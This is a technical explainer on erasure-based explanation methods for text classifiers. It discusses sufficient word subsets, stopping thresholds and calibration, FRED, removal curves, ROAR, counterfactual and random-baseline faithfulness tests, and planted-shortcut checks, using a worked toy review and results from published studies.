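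With a threshold of 0.5, the search first finds {"wonderful"} in the toy review, then {"great"}, and then stops, because the other four words have a logit of −1.5. It therefore shows that the two words are redundant, which input reduction does not. Together the two subsets form the decision-changing set from the previous section. Carter and colleagues proved that masking all the subsets always takes the output below the threshold, but their union isn't always minimal. In the variant that needs both words of praise, the search returns the single subset {"great", "wonderful"}, although erasing either word would be enough. Each sweep over a 200-word text takes 20,100 runs, and because the subsets can't share words, the search misses combinations that overlap.

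The main experiment on text used LSTMs that predicted ratings from beer reviews. In one review, the method found three separate subsets of words that each justified a high rating for aroma. When other methods, including leave-one-out scoring, were limited to the same number of words, the words they chose often failed to reach the threshold. Carter and colleagues also trained a convolutional network, and subsets that were sufficient for one network were usually insufficient for the other. The convolutional network often relied on general praise such as "delicious", while the LSTM's subsets included combinations such as "complex aroma". Feng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a second SNLI model gave their reduced texts the same label 81.3% of the time. That test is easier because the second model only has to pick the same one of three labels, with no particular confidence.

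### Real patterns or empty confidence?

If people find a fragment meaningless, the classifier may be overconfident, or it may have found a pattern that people don't notice. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, tried to distinguish these explanations using small photographs from ten categories. They masked all but the 5% of pixels in each picture that best preserved the network's prediction. One network was 94.8% accurate on these pixels, compared with 95.2% on full pictures. With a random 5% of pixels, its accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. Four people shown the selected pixels were right 19.2% of the time.

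The researchers then trained new networks on only the remnants. These were about 95% accurate on remnants of pictures they had not seen, which Carter and colleagues take as proof that the pixels contain real statistical patterns. But the original network selected the pixels to support its own prediction, so the new networks may have learned to infer that prediction from the pixels' arrangement. Another network of the same design, trained on full pictures, was only 25.8% accurate on the remnants. Carter and colleagues attribute this to different networks relying on different patterns, but the same result would also be expected if part of the signal came from the selection.

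They do agree with Feng and colleagues that an explanation should show nonsensical patterns if the model relies on them. But the search can also produce odd patterns itself. One network's remnants clustered along the bottom edge of the pictures because of how the search broke ties.

More recent tests on text show that a subset of words may be sufficient only under particular conditions. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) distinguish subsets that preserve the label when a fixed symbol replaces the other words from subsets that usually preserve it when random words replace them. They applied the sufficient-subset search to BERT classifiers. On film reviews, the search kept 22.6% of the text, and 97.9% of the subsets preserved the label when BERT's mask symbol replaced the other words. On SNLI, only 49.3% did.

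An alternative is to train the classifier to output a sufficient subset along with its label, penalizing subsets that are too large or fail to preserve the label. On SNLI, 95.9% of these subsets passed the mask test, but as with entropy training, they were longer, containing 39% of the text instead of 12.7%. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

### Reducing prompts for language models

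Recent experiments with large language models mostly shorten something other than the text to be classified. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a prompt containing worked examples of how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, a technique for finding the smallest input that still triggers a software bug. It tries to discard large chunks first, then smaller ones if that fails. Six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters still produced the same formulas after an average of 65.3% of the prompt's characters had been removed. Unlike "did", the text that remained made some sense, since it kept the labels and logical expressions and lost most of the ordinary prose. But this was a single case study with a highly structured task.

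Wang, Hu and Bing (2025), in *Evolving Prompts In-Context*, also erased parts of the examples in a prompt, to improve accuracy. Seemingly incoherent prompts often worked better than the originals. They repeated a greedy search on a classification task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, erasing tokens in different random orders, and got different prompts with very different accuracies. Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, applied greedy elimination to the reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. The steps that preserved one model's answer also preserved it in models from other families 85% of the time.

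Current models are still sensitive to missing words. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed words from questions by grammatical category, starting with articles, prepositions and similar words, without checking whether the answer stayed the same. Across eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, accuracy fell as more words were removed, in the worst cases to single digits. A search that checks the label after every removal would have rejected many of those cuts, so the short remainders it produces are weak evidence of how well a model handles missing words in general.

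## When should the erasing stop?

Most of the searches for decision-changing sets stop as soon as the label changes, but other stopping rules are in use, and each answers a different question about the classifier. In the toy review, greedy erasure removes "cast", "great" and "wonderful" in turn, and the probability goes from 0.818 to 0.731, 0.731 and 0.119. The rule determines where along this path the search ends:

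| Stopping rule | Question it answers | Words erased from the toy review |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes | Which words keep the text on this side of the boundary? | cast, great, wonderful |
| Another label reaches a probability of 0.7 | What has to go before the classifier clearly prefers another label? | cast, great, wonderful |
| Confidence has fallen by 10% of its starting value | Which words account for a set share of the confidence? | cast |
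| Two words, or a third of the text, are gone | Which words does the search pick first? | cast, great |
| No remaining word scores above 0.1 | Which words have a large effect on their own? | none |
| The search has used ten runs | What can the search find at this cost? | cast |

(The ten runs exclude the one on the full review, and they end partway through the second round.)

The 10% rule gives the worst answer here. It reports only "cast", which adds 0.5 to the logit, and omits the words of praise that add 3.

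A label change is easy to interpret and needs no extra threshold, but the change can be marginal. If erasing a set moves the probability from 0.52 to 0.49, a small disturbance could restore the old label. Probabilities can shift slightly even when the text stays the same. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom and Weigang (2026) asked Jev, a commercial System One model, the same questions three times. It chose the same answer for 99.3% of the texts, but about 5% of its probabilities differed by more than 0.01. Requiring a margin guards against such small shifts. For example, *TIGTEC* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2023) requires the new label's probability to exceed 1/*k* by a set amount, where *k* is the number of labels.

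Rules based on a fall in confidence can explain decisions that a label-change rule can't. No erasure can change the label of the toy review "dull plot", but erasing "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.881 to 0.731. This is a relative fall of 17%, so a 10% rule correctly reports "dull".

Using a fixed number of words makes explanations easy to compare and display, but the number is often arbitrary. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) lists earlier studies that used one or two, five, ten or eleven words. It also describes a study that counted every word with a score above 0.1 as important. Scores tend to be smaller in longer sentences, so that cut-off excludes more words in them.

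A compute limit stops the search for reasons unrelated to the classifier. If the search runs out of time, a smaller set may exist, or the label may be impossible to change, so the explanation should include a note that the search was incomplete. SEDC's limit on rounds is one example. *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (Gilo and Markovitch, 2024) allows 2,000 calls to the language models that propose and check rewrites, and returns the best rewrite found by then. Limits are useful for comparing search methods. Hase and colleagues gave all methods the same compute limit, and only their parallel local search, which improves several candidate sets by small changes, consistently beat random search.

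### The same threshold on a different scale

Suppose someone halves every logit of the toy classifier. All labels stay the same, because halving a number doesn't change its sign. But the probability of the full review falls from 0.818 to 0.679, and erasing "cast" now lowers it to 0.622. This is a fall of 8.4% instead of 10.6%, so the 10% rule no longer stops at "cast". It continues until "wonderful" is gone and returns three words. These are the results for other thresholds:

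| Required fall in confidence | Original classifier | Logits halved |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8.4% | cast | cast |
| 8.4% to 10.6% | cast | cast, great, wonderful |
| 10.6% to 60.4% | cast, great, wonderful | cast, great, wonderful |
| 60.4% to 85.4% | cast, great, wonderful | never reached |
| Above 85.4% | never reached | never reached |

Doubling the logits also takes "cast" below the threshold. The probability then falls from 0.953 to 0.881, or 7.5%.

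Confidence thresholds therefore depend on calibration, which is how well a classifier's probabilities match its accuracy. A calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when it gives its chosen label a probability of 0.8. Neural networks are often overconfident. The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single number, the temperature, fitted on held-out examples. Halving the logits corresponds to a temperature of 2.

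Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, tested how calibration affects explanations of image classifiers. For one network with 100 labels, temperature scaling reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.20 to 0.04. The predicted labels stayed the same, but the explanations from all four methods changed. They changed most for two methods that use only the classifier's outputs, as erasure does. When Scafarto and colleagues removed the pixels that these methods ranked highest, confidence fell faster, relative to its starting value, in the calibrated networks. With three or more labels, a new temperature can also change which word has the highest leave-one-out score.

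Calibrating before setting a threshold removes arbitrary differences in scale, so the original and halved toy classifiers would become identical. But the probabilities may not stay calibrated once words are missing. Brom and Weigang set confidence thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of the accepted answers would be correct, and ordinary typing errors pushed accuracy below that level. Erasing words may well do the same.

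A 10% fall can mean different things in different classifiers, even when they are well calibrated. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) studies the average fall in confidence as words are erased in order of importance. It uses toy models to show that the highest and lowest possible values of this average depend on how a model combines its inputs. In the toy review, no erasure can lower confidence by more than 85.4%, or 60.4% if the logits are halved. The paper rescales the average by each model's own limits, which takes a lot of computation.

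For a classifier with two labels, a simpler solution is to replace the fall in probability with how far the logit has moved towards the boundary, as a fraction of its original distance. Erasing "cast" takes the toy logit from 1.5 to 1, or from 0.75 to 0.5 after halving. Both are a third of the way to zero, where the label changes.

Some classifiers don't report their confidence precisely enough for these methods. Jev rounds probabilities to two decimals, and Brom and Weigang found that it returned 1.00 for 71–79% of complete texts. They split longer texts into eight pieces and shorter ones into single words. For 58–67% of the pieces, the probability was 1.00 both with and without the piece, so the size of its effect was unknown. A greedy search would have to choose arbitrarily among many such pieces.

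A high starting confidence also doesn't indicate how many words must be erased. In the same study, a version of Laya, an open model of the same type, classified a Portuguese request as a time conversion with 99.7% confidence. Deleting just the word "horária" removed almost all of that confidence. For a request for calendar notifications, the model's confidence was 99.99%, and no single deletion changed its decision.

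### FRED, a method built on a threshold

*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) makes the threshold an explicit part of its method, FRED. FRED creates thousands of altered copies of the text, in which each word has a 50% chance of being replaced, rather than erasing words from the full text one after another. One version replaces words with a mask symbol. The other uses a random word of the same part of speech and, where possible, the opposite sentiment, so "great" might become "awful".

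For a set of words *E*, FRED defines the drop as

Δ(*E*) = *m* − *m*(*E*)

where *m* is the classifier's average confidence over all copies and *m*(*E*) is its average over the copies in which every word of *E* is missing. FRED then looks for the smallest set with

Δ(*E*) ≥ *ε* · *m*

The default threshold *ε* is 0.15. The search tries single words, then pairs, and so on up to ten words. If no set reaches the threshold, the search returns the set with the largest drop. Readers can easily mistake this set for a successful explanation.

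The toy review is short enough to calculate the averages exactly. With masking, *m* is 0.688:

| Threshold | Smallest set that reaches it | Drop as a share of *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | great (or wonderful) | 22% |
| 30% | great, wonderful | 66% |
| 70% | cast, great, wonderful | 72% |
| 75% | none | – |

FRED detects both words of praise, although their leave-one-out scores are zero. Half of the copies without "great" also lack "wonderful", and those copies lose the bonus. "Cast" gets only 5%. But at the default threshold of 15%, FRED stops after one of the two words of praise, and erasing that word alone from the actual review changes nothing. At 30%, it returns exactly the minimal set of words whose erasure changes the decision. FRED's 15% doesn't measure a drop from the full review's confidence, so it isn't comparable with 15% in greedy erasure.

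The number of copies follows from the longest set allowed. A given set of *L* words is missing from a copy with probability 1/2^*L*, so the chance that at least one of *n* copies lacks the whole set is 1 − (1 − 1/2^*L*)^*n*. To make this at least *α*, FRED uses

*n* = log(1 − *α*) / log(1 − 1/2^*L*)

rounded up. With *L* = 10 and *α* = 0.95, this gives 3,067 copies. For single words that is plenty, because about half of the copies lack any given word. But a set of ten words is missing from only three copies on average, and its estimated drop depends heavily on what else happens to be missing from those three. Since the search picks sets with large estimated drops, it will tend to favour large sets that were lucky.

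### What Lopardo and colleagues proved and measured

Lopardo and colleagues proved that FRED behaves sensibly on two kinds of simple classifier, assuming exact averages and masking. On a linear classifier, it never selects words that count against the label, and it adds the other words in order of contribution, largest first, until the drop reaches the threshold. The second kind of classifier gives a label only if every word on a list is present. In that case, FRED selects the listed word that occurs least often in the text, because removing every copy of that word breaks the rule with the fewest erasures. Neither result covers words that can substitute for each other, such as "great" and "wonderful".

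The experiments compared FRED with LIME, SHAP (which averages a word's effect over many combinations of other words) and Anchors (which looks for words that preserve the label while the others vary). These are the results for a RoBERTa sentiment classifier on 100 film reviews from the website IMDb:

| Method | Share of the text highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRED, masking | 6.9% | 0.249 | 0.201 |
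| FRED, replacement words | 3.8% | 0.209 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 3.8% | 0.219 | 0.348 |
| SHAP | 3.8% | 0.149 | 0.621 |
| Anchors | 3.7% | 0.228 | 0.463 |

This table does not support Lopardo and colleagues' conclusion that both versions of FRED are significantly more faithful than the other methods. The masking version has the best scores, but it also highlighted almost twice as much text, as they acknowledge. The replacement version highlighted as much text as LIME and scored slightly worse on both measures. The comprehensiveness scores also vary so much between reviews that each average over 100 reviews has a standard error of about 0.04, roughly twice the gap between FRED and Anchors.

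The results also depend on how often FRED replaces words. When each word had a 10% chance of being replaced instead of 50%, with the same threshold of 15%, the masking version highlighted 9.0% of each review and its comprehensiveness almost doubled, to 0.488. The toy classifier shows how this can happen. At 10%, a copy without "great" usually still contains "wonderful", so the drop for "great" shrinks from 22% to 7%. No single word then reaches the threshold, so the explanation needs two. Anyone who reports a threshold for FRED should therefore also report the replacement rate.

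Repeated runs can give different explanations because the copies are random. Lopardo and colleagues measured the overlap between runs, where 1 means identical sets. With a logistic classifier on IMDb reviews, the overlap was 0.595 for FRED with masking and 0.950 for LIME.

A very long explanation is a sign that the search may never have met the threshold. DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, had not been trained for the task, so its accuracy on restaurant reviews was 50.0%, no better than guessing. FRED with masking highlighted 70% of the average review for DistilBERT, compared with 12.7% for RoBERTa. Erasing words probably had so little effect on DistilBERT's confidence that the search kept adding words until it reached its limit.

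### A length for each text

Reviews differ in how much evidence they contain, so a single length won't suit them all. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Flexible Instance-Specific Rationalization of NLP Models*, choose a length for each text. They rank its words with any attribution method and mask the top word, then the top two, and so on up to a cap. The explanation is the set that changed the classifier's output the most. They tested the method with BERT and related models on four datasets, then repeated it with the cap doubled:

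| Dataset | Cap | Average length | Doubled cap | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 20% | 16% | 40% | 30% |
| News articles | 20% | 16% | 40% | 33% |
| Abstracts of medical trials | 10% | 7.5% | 20% | 15% |
| Questions about passages (MultiRC) | 20% | 15% | 40% | 29% |

On the two datasets with long texts, these explanations were usually more comprehensive than those at the full cap, despite being shorter. On film reviews and news, picking the top-ranked words gave equal or slightly lower comprehensiveness. Sufficiency was usually worse, as expected when fewer words remain.

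Chrysostomou and Aletras's method adjusts the length within a range that someone still has to choose, although they conclude that it frees people from having to choose a length in advance. Doubling the cap roughly doubled the average length. Confidence tends to keep falling as more supporting words disappear, so the largest change often comes near the cap.

They also tried stopping as soon as masking another word made little difference. This worked slightly worse on short texts and much worse on long ones, where the search stopped before it had found all the important words. The same would happen in the toy review, where erasing "great" after "cast" changes nothing, so the search would stop just before "wonderful".

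Checking the output less often is a safer way to save time. On MultiRC, checking after every 2% of the text instead of after every word cut the time per text from 3.07 to 0.51 seconds and lowered normalized comprehensiveness only from 0.63 to 0.62.

Kamp and colleagues choose how many words to highlight without running the classifier again. They select every word whose score is above the text's average and higher than the scores of both neighbouring words. On e-SNLI, this selected an average of 4.5 words with a version of SHAP and 7.3 with Integrated Gradients, a method based on how the output responds to small changes. People had marked about four words. The rule suits readers who want one highlight per phrase, but it doesn't test whether erasing the selected words together changes the output. In the toy review, it would pick only "cast" from the leave-one-out scores.

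### Choosing and reporting a threshold

Published defaults are a poor substitute for testing. Lopardo and colleagues give no reason for choosing 0.15, and the example that introduces their method uses 0.5. Their only reason for the ten-word limit is their belief that highlighting a large part of a text isn't helpful.

A better approach is to run the search on held-out texts with a range of thresholds and plot the average number of erased words against the threshold. It helps to also plot the share of texts that never reach the threshold, since averaging over successful searches leaves out the hardest cases. A good threshold lies on a flat part of the curve, where a small change barely affects the number of erased words. For greedy erasure on the toy review, any threshold between 11% and 85% gives the same three words, while 10% is next to a jump. Fixing the threshold before explaining the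 texts of interest also prevents people from adjusting it until the expected words appear.

Two thresholds can give sets of the same size with different words, so the number of erased words is not enough information by itself. The number also affects comparisons between methods. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) points out that highlighting too few words leaves out important ones, while highlighting too many makes methods seem to agree more than they do.

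Classifiers with more than two labels need separate curves for each predicted label, because the same fall in confidence can have different consequences. If the top two labels have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.38, a fall of about 5% in the first can change the decision. If the top label falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and three others share the rest equally, the decision stays the same. The explanation should also name the competing label. Brom and Weigang gave their models five possible answers, then replaced the three that were neither the model's choice nor the runner-up. In 68–79% of cases, the choice or the runner-up changed, so an explanation of why one had beaten the other no longer applied.

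An explanation is more informative if it includes the results just below and above the chosen threshold. For the toy review, that means reporting "cast" at 10% and "cast", "great" and "wonderful" at 11%.

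## How can we test whether the highlighted words are the ones the classifier used?

A trained network has no rule that researchers can read, so they test explanations of it indirectly. They predict what should happen if the highlighted words mattered, then check whether it does.

### Removal and retention curves

The most common test is the removal curve, the deletion test that Kim and colleagues used to compare replacement rules. It removes words from the text in ranked order, starting with the highest, and tracks the probability of the original label. If the ranking is faithful, that probability should fall early. A retention curve starts with an empty text and adds the words in the same order, so the probability should rise early.

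Here are both curves for two rankings of the toy review. One ranks the words by leave-one-out score, breaking ties alphabetically: cast, great, music, plot, wonderful, dull. The other puts the decisive pair, "great" and "wonderful", first: great, wonderful, cast, music, plot, dull.

| Number of words | Erased, leave-one-out order | Erased, decisive pair first | Kept, leave-one-out order | Kept, decisive pair first |
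|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.818 | 0.378 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.731 | 0.182 | 0.924 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.924 | 0.924 |
| 6 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.818 | 0.818 |

Averaged over all seven rows, comprehensiveness is 0.228 for the leave-one-out order and 0.468 for the other order. The average sufficiencies, 0.080 and 0.015, are much closer because one word of praise is enough to restore the label, and both orders have one among their first two words.

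A steep fall shows that the output depended on the erased words, given the replacement rule, but the out-of-distribution objection still applies.

### Why erasure does well on tests that erase

Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, proved that leave-one-out scoring is the best possible method on two published tests. One checks whether erasing the top-ranked word changes the label. The other measures the rank correlation between a method's scores and the fall in probability when each word is erased alone. Leave-one-out scores are those falls, so the correlation is 1 by definition, even for the toy review, where leave-one-out scoring gives zero to both words that decide the label.

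I think the proof for label changes holds only when there are two labels. Suppose three labels have probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Erasing one word changes these to 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, while erasing another changes them to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15. Leave-one-out scoring ranks the first word higher because erasing it lowers the original label's probability more, but only erasing the second changes the label.

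The advantage shrinks when a test erases several words together. On film-review sentences classified by RoBERTa, Zhou and Shah measured an average comprehensiveness of 0.509 for leave-one-out scores and 0.218 for random ones. They then used a beam search to find rankings that best combined comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which raised comprehensiveness to 0.740. They think people who trust a measure should search for the explanation that maximises it. They checked whether the search was exploiting quirks of the classifier and found no strong evidence that it was. Even so, a high score on a measure that the search optimised shows only that the search worked, so evidence of faithfulness has to come from another test.

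The replacement rule also matters. Plain deletion lost its lead when Pham and colleagues filled the gaps with BERT's suggestions.

### Training a new classifier without the words

Erasing words can change a classifier's output because information is lost or because the remaining text looks strange to the classifier. One way to tell these apart is to train a new classifier on texts without the highest-scoring words, as Pham and colleagues did. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed this test for images, called ROAR for "remove and retrain". It compared the new classifier's accuracy with that of one trained on images with random pixels removed.

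An image classifier had an accuracy of 76.68% on complete photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels reduced this to 0.5%, but a network trained on pictures altered in this way reached 63.53%. Most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy therefore came from not having been trained on such pictures, rather than from the missing information.

If accuracy falls further than it does with random removal, the removed pixels or words carried information about the label. If it doesn't, they may have been useless, or the rest of the input may have contained the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." Masking "great" leaves a review that is still obviously positive. The paper's version of the test, Recursive ROAR, masks a tenth of the tokens, retrains the classifier,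 recalculates the scores and masks the next tenth, so "liked" can rise in the ranking once "great" is gone. With LSTM and RoBERTa classifiers on eight datasets, no method was consistently the most faithful. On a set of long medical records, gradient scores beat random ones only in the recursive version.

A more basic weakness of retraining is that it tests a new classifier instead of the one that needs explaining. The toy classifier has no weight for "boring". But if "boring" is common in negative reviews, an explanation that wrongly highlights it will pass ROAR, because a classifier retrained without the word will be less accurate. ROAR measures how useful the highlighted words are for predicting the label, which is only indirect evidence that the original classifier used them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that blurry attributions persistently score better on the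 test.

Madsen and colleagues later developed masked fine-tuning, which lets the recursive test run on the fine-tuned classifier itself, without repeated training or a change of classifier.

### Letting a generator rewrite the highlighted words

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, avoid leaving gaps in the text by having a second language model fill them. The test masks the 10% of tokens that the explanation ranks highest, and the second model replaces them with words meant to produce a given label. If the classifier's label doesn't change, the test masks 20% of the tokens, and so on up to 50%. A more faithful explanation should need fewer rewritten tokens to change the label.

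The classifier was Gemma-2b, either fine-tuned for each task or used as released in its instruction-following version. These are the average percentages of tokens masked over 200 texts per dataset, with the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as the editor:

| Method | SST-2, fine-tuned | IMDb, fine-tuned | AG News, fine-tuned | SST-2, as released | IMDb, as released | AG News, as released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
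| Leave-one-out | 35.5 | 32.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 43.1 | 45.0 |
| Gradient size | 33.5 | 29.1 | 42.9 | 41.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Gradient × input | 40.5 | 36.1 | 43.1 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.7 | 43.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 | 43.4 | 45.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 44.1 | 44.0 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Random words | 44.6 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 44.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

(Gradients measure how strongly the output responds to small changes in the numbers that represent a word. KernelSHAP is a version of SHAP that fits a linear model to altered copies of the text.)

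For the fine-tuned classifier, leave-one-out scores and gradient size did clearly better than random words on both sets of film reviews, while KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did not. Integrated Gradients may have done worse because it averaged gradients over only five steps here, compared with 50 in Recursive ROAR. On AG News, which has four labels, no method was much better than random. The differences look small partly because a text whose label never changes still counts as 50%.

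Leave-one-out scoring isn't favored by the design of this test, so the method's lead over random words is better evidence than a good removal curve would be. But as with any rewrite, the new words can change the label by themselves, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh acknowledge that the editor may pick up the classifier's shortcuts and use them to change the label.

They checked how natural the altered texts were by counting those to which the classifier's language model gave a lower probability than it gave to 99% of the original sentences. For the released version on SST-2, with words chosen by leave-one-out scores, 97.3% of texts with the unknown symbol were this unlikely, compared with 32.8% of texts with deleted words and between 1.3% and 10.9% of texts with rewritten words. After fine-tuning, the figure was below 3% for every replacement rule. They point out that fine-tuning can make a model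 insensitive to unnatural text, so the low figures don't necessarily show that the texts were natural.

### Comparison with random words

A large fall in confidence means little if erasing any other words would have caused the same fall. Basu and Chakraborty built ICE around this comparison. It keeps the highest-scoring 20% of tokens, removes or replaces the rest, and calculates how much of the original confidence survives:

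retention = (*p*(*r* alone) − *p*(empty text)) / (*p*(*x*) − *p*(empty text))

For the language models, ICE does the same with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of these sets that the highlighted tokens beat, so an uninformative explanation should score about 50%. The result for a single text also has a *p*-value:

*p* = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random sets)

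Comparing an explanation with random baselines can reverse the conclusion about whether it is faithful. In one comparison, ICE evaluated reasoning steps instead of words. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on commonsense questions but a win rate of only 19% against random baselines, because removing almost anything damaged the output.

For words, Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Across six languages other than English, the win rates for attention weights ranged from 12.0% to 82.7%. Both extremes come from German, so the range doesn't measure differences between languages. DeepSeek 7B had the lowest rate when the gaps were filled with words from other texts, and Qwen 2.5-7B had the highest with deletion. DeepSeek's win rate with deletion was 43.2%.

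The replacement rule can make a large difference in English too. On e-SNLI, the win rate for Llama 3.2 was 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with words from other texts. Qwen's win rate was nearly the same under both rules (77.3% and 77.5%), which is much stronger evidence that the classifier used the highlighted words. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two replacement rules and treating any disagreement between them as uncertainty about the explanation. The wording of the prompt also matters. With GPT-2 on SST-2, the win rate for attention weights ranged from 43.4% to 72.7% across five wordings of the task.

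Some of the extreme results may be unreliable. GPT-2's win rate on French was 15.8% in the main experiment, but 49.0% in a separate experiment on highlight length that included the same 20% setting.

### What a score below chance means

A win rate below 50% means the highlighted words preserved the prediction less well than most random sets. Basu and Chakraborty call such explanations "anti-faithful" and found them in 18 of 56 English tests with deletion. Most came from gradient scores, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence, such as "a", above words like "gorgeous". A rate of 49% may be noise, but one of 15% suggests the method systematically picks words that don't support the label.

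Words with a low win rate may still have affected the output. If an explanation of the toy review highlights "dull" and "plot", keeping only those words gives a logit of −2. No pair of words gives a lower logit, so the win rate is 0%. But highlighting "dull" is correct if the explanation is meant to show every influential word, including those that count against the label. Gradient size doesn't show whether a word counts for or against the label, so a method based on it can score below chance because it highlights opposing evidence.

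Redundancy can also make a good explanation look mediocre. Keeping "great" and "wonderful" beats only eight of the 15 possible pairs in the toy review, or 53%, because one word of praise works as well as two. ICE would rate this explanation as near-random. If the test erased the highlighted words instead of keeping them, the pair would beat all 14 others.

The significance tests need similar care. For BERT, ICE used 100 random sets per text, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/101, or about 0.0099. It then applied a correction for testing many texts, meant to keep false findings to 10% of all positive ones. If this correction covers all 500 texts of a dataset together, none can count as significant unless at least 50 do. The tables for BERT often report "0% significant", but this could happen even when dozens of explanations beat every random set.

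### Explanations of unequal size

Random sets of equal size allow a fair comparison with chance, but two explanation methods may still keep different amounts of text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found this problem in two measures, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which treat each word's score as a probability. A word with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being kept when the test measures sufficiency, and of being removed when it measures comprehensiveness. A method with higher scores overall therefore keeps or removes more words, whether or not it ranks them better.

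Suppose one method scores "great" and "wonderful" 0.8 each and the other four words of the toy review 0.2 each. A second method scores the same two words 0.64 each and the other four 0.04 each. Both methods rank the words identically, but the sufficiency test would keep an average of 2.4 words with the first and 1.44 with the second.

Huang and Chan's correction raises every score *s* to a power *α*, chosen so that the average is a fixed target *π*:

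(1/*m*) Σ *sᵢ*^*α* = *π*

where *m* is the number of words. In the example, a target of 0.24 requires *α* = 2 for the former method and *α* = 1 for the latter, after which their scores are the same. Repeating the test with different targets shows whether a method finds a few sufficient words or covers the evidence more broadly. The correction doesn't solve the problem of strange inputs, because the test still replaces missing words with zero vectors.

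Explanations made of phrases also need a correction for length, because an item can be one token, a pair of tokens or a pair of phrases, and comparing the "top three" favours the longer items. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, count the distinct tokens in the top phrase pairs for each text, then add items to the other explanations until they contain the same number of tokens. At equal size, single tokens had better comprehensiveness and phrase pairs had better sufficiency. However, the phrase pairs still determine the size used for each text, so single-token explanations are never tested at the size that suits them best. The paper also appears in Sun's doctoral thesis (2026), *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which warns against relying on any one measure.

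### Agreement with people

Sun and her co-authors also compared explanations with words that people had marked. They used average precision, which is high when an explanation ranks the marked words near the top. Phrase pairs matched the marked words well but had low comprehensiveness, which the thesis describes as a trade-off.

Agreement measures plausibility, so a low score doesn't show that an explanation is unfaithful. A correct explanation of the toy review would lose precision for including "cast", which few people would mark. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation between agreement and win rates on e-SNLI (below 0.04 in absolute value for three language models), although their samples were too small to rule out a weak correlation.

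### Scrambling the weights

A simple check can catch explanations that have little to do with the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaces a network's trained weights with random ones, everywhere at once, layer by layer in sequence, or in one layer at a time. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. Some popular methods for images failed this check. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) gives the example of guided backpropagation, which alters the usual gradient calculation to make sharper pictures. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the highlights from Integrated Gradients changed substantially when a BERT text classifier's weights were randomized.

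Passing this check is weak evidence that the highlighted words are the ones the classifier used. Leave-one-out scores are computed directly from the classifier's output, so replacing its weights will normally change them. Reversing the sign of every score would make the explanation badly wrong, but the scores would still change just as much when the weights were replaced.

Failing isn't always conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the data and the task. Guided backpropagation passed in its experiments, where each picture contained several objects but only one determined the label.

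### Planting a shortcut

The most direct test is to build a classifier known to rely on particular words. An experimenter adds a made-up word such as "qex" to some training texts and gives them all the same label, whatever else they contain. After training, the experimenter adds "qex" to new texts to confirm that the classifier has learned the shortcut. A faithful explanation of those predictions should rank "qex" at the top. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) developed this test into a protocol for text classifiers, including shortcuts made of several tokens in a particular order. Some settings of the explanation methods that earlier work had dismissed as inferior were better at finding the shortcuts.

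The form of the shortcut affects which methods pass. Suppose a variant of the toy classifier subtracts 6 from the logit if "qex" is present. Adding the word once to the full review lowers the logit from 1.5 to −4.5, and leave-one-out scoring easily identifies it. But if the review contains "qex" twice, erasing either copy alone doesn't change the logit, so both copies score zero and leave-one-out misses the shortcut.

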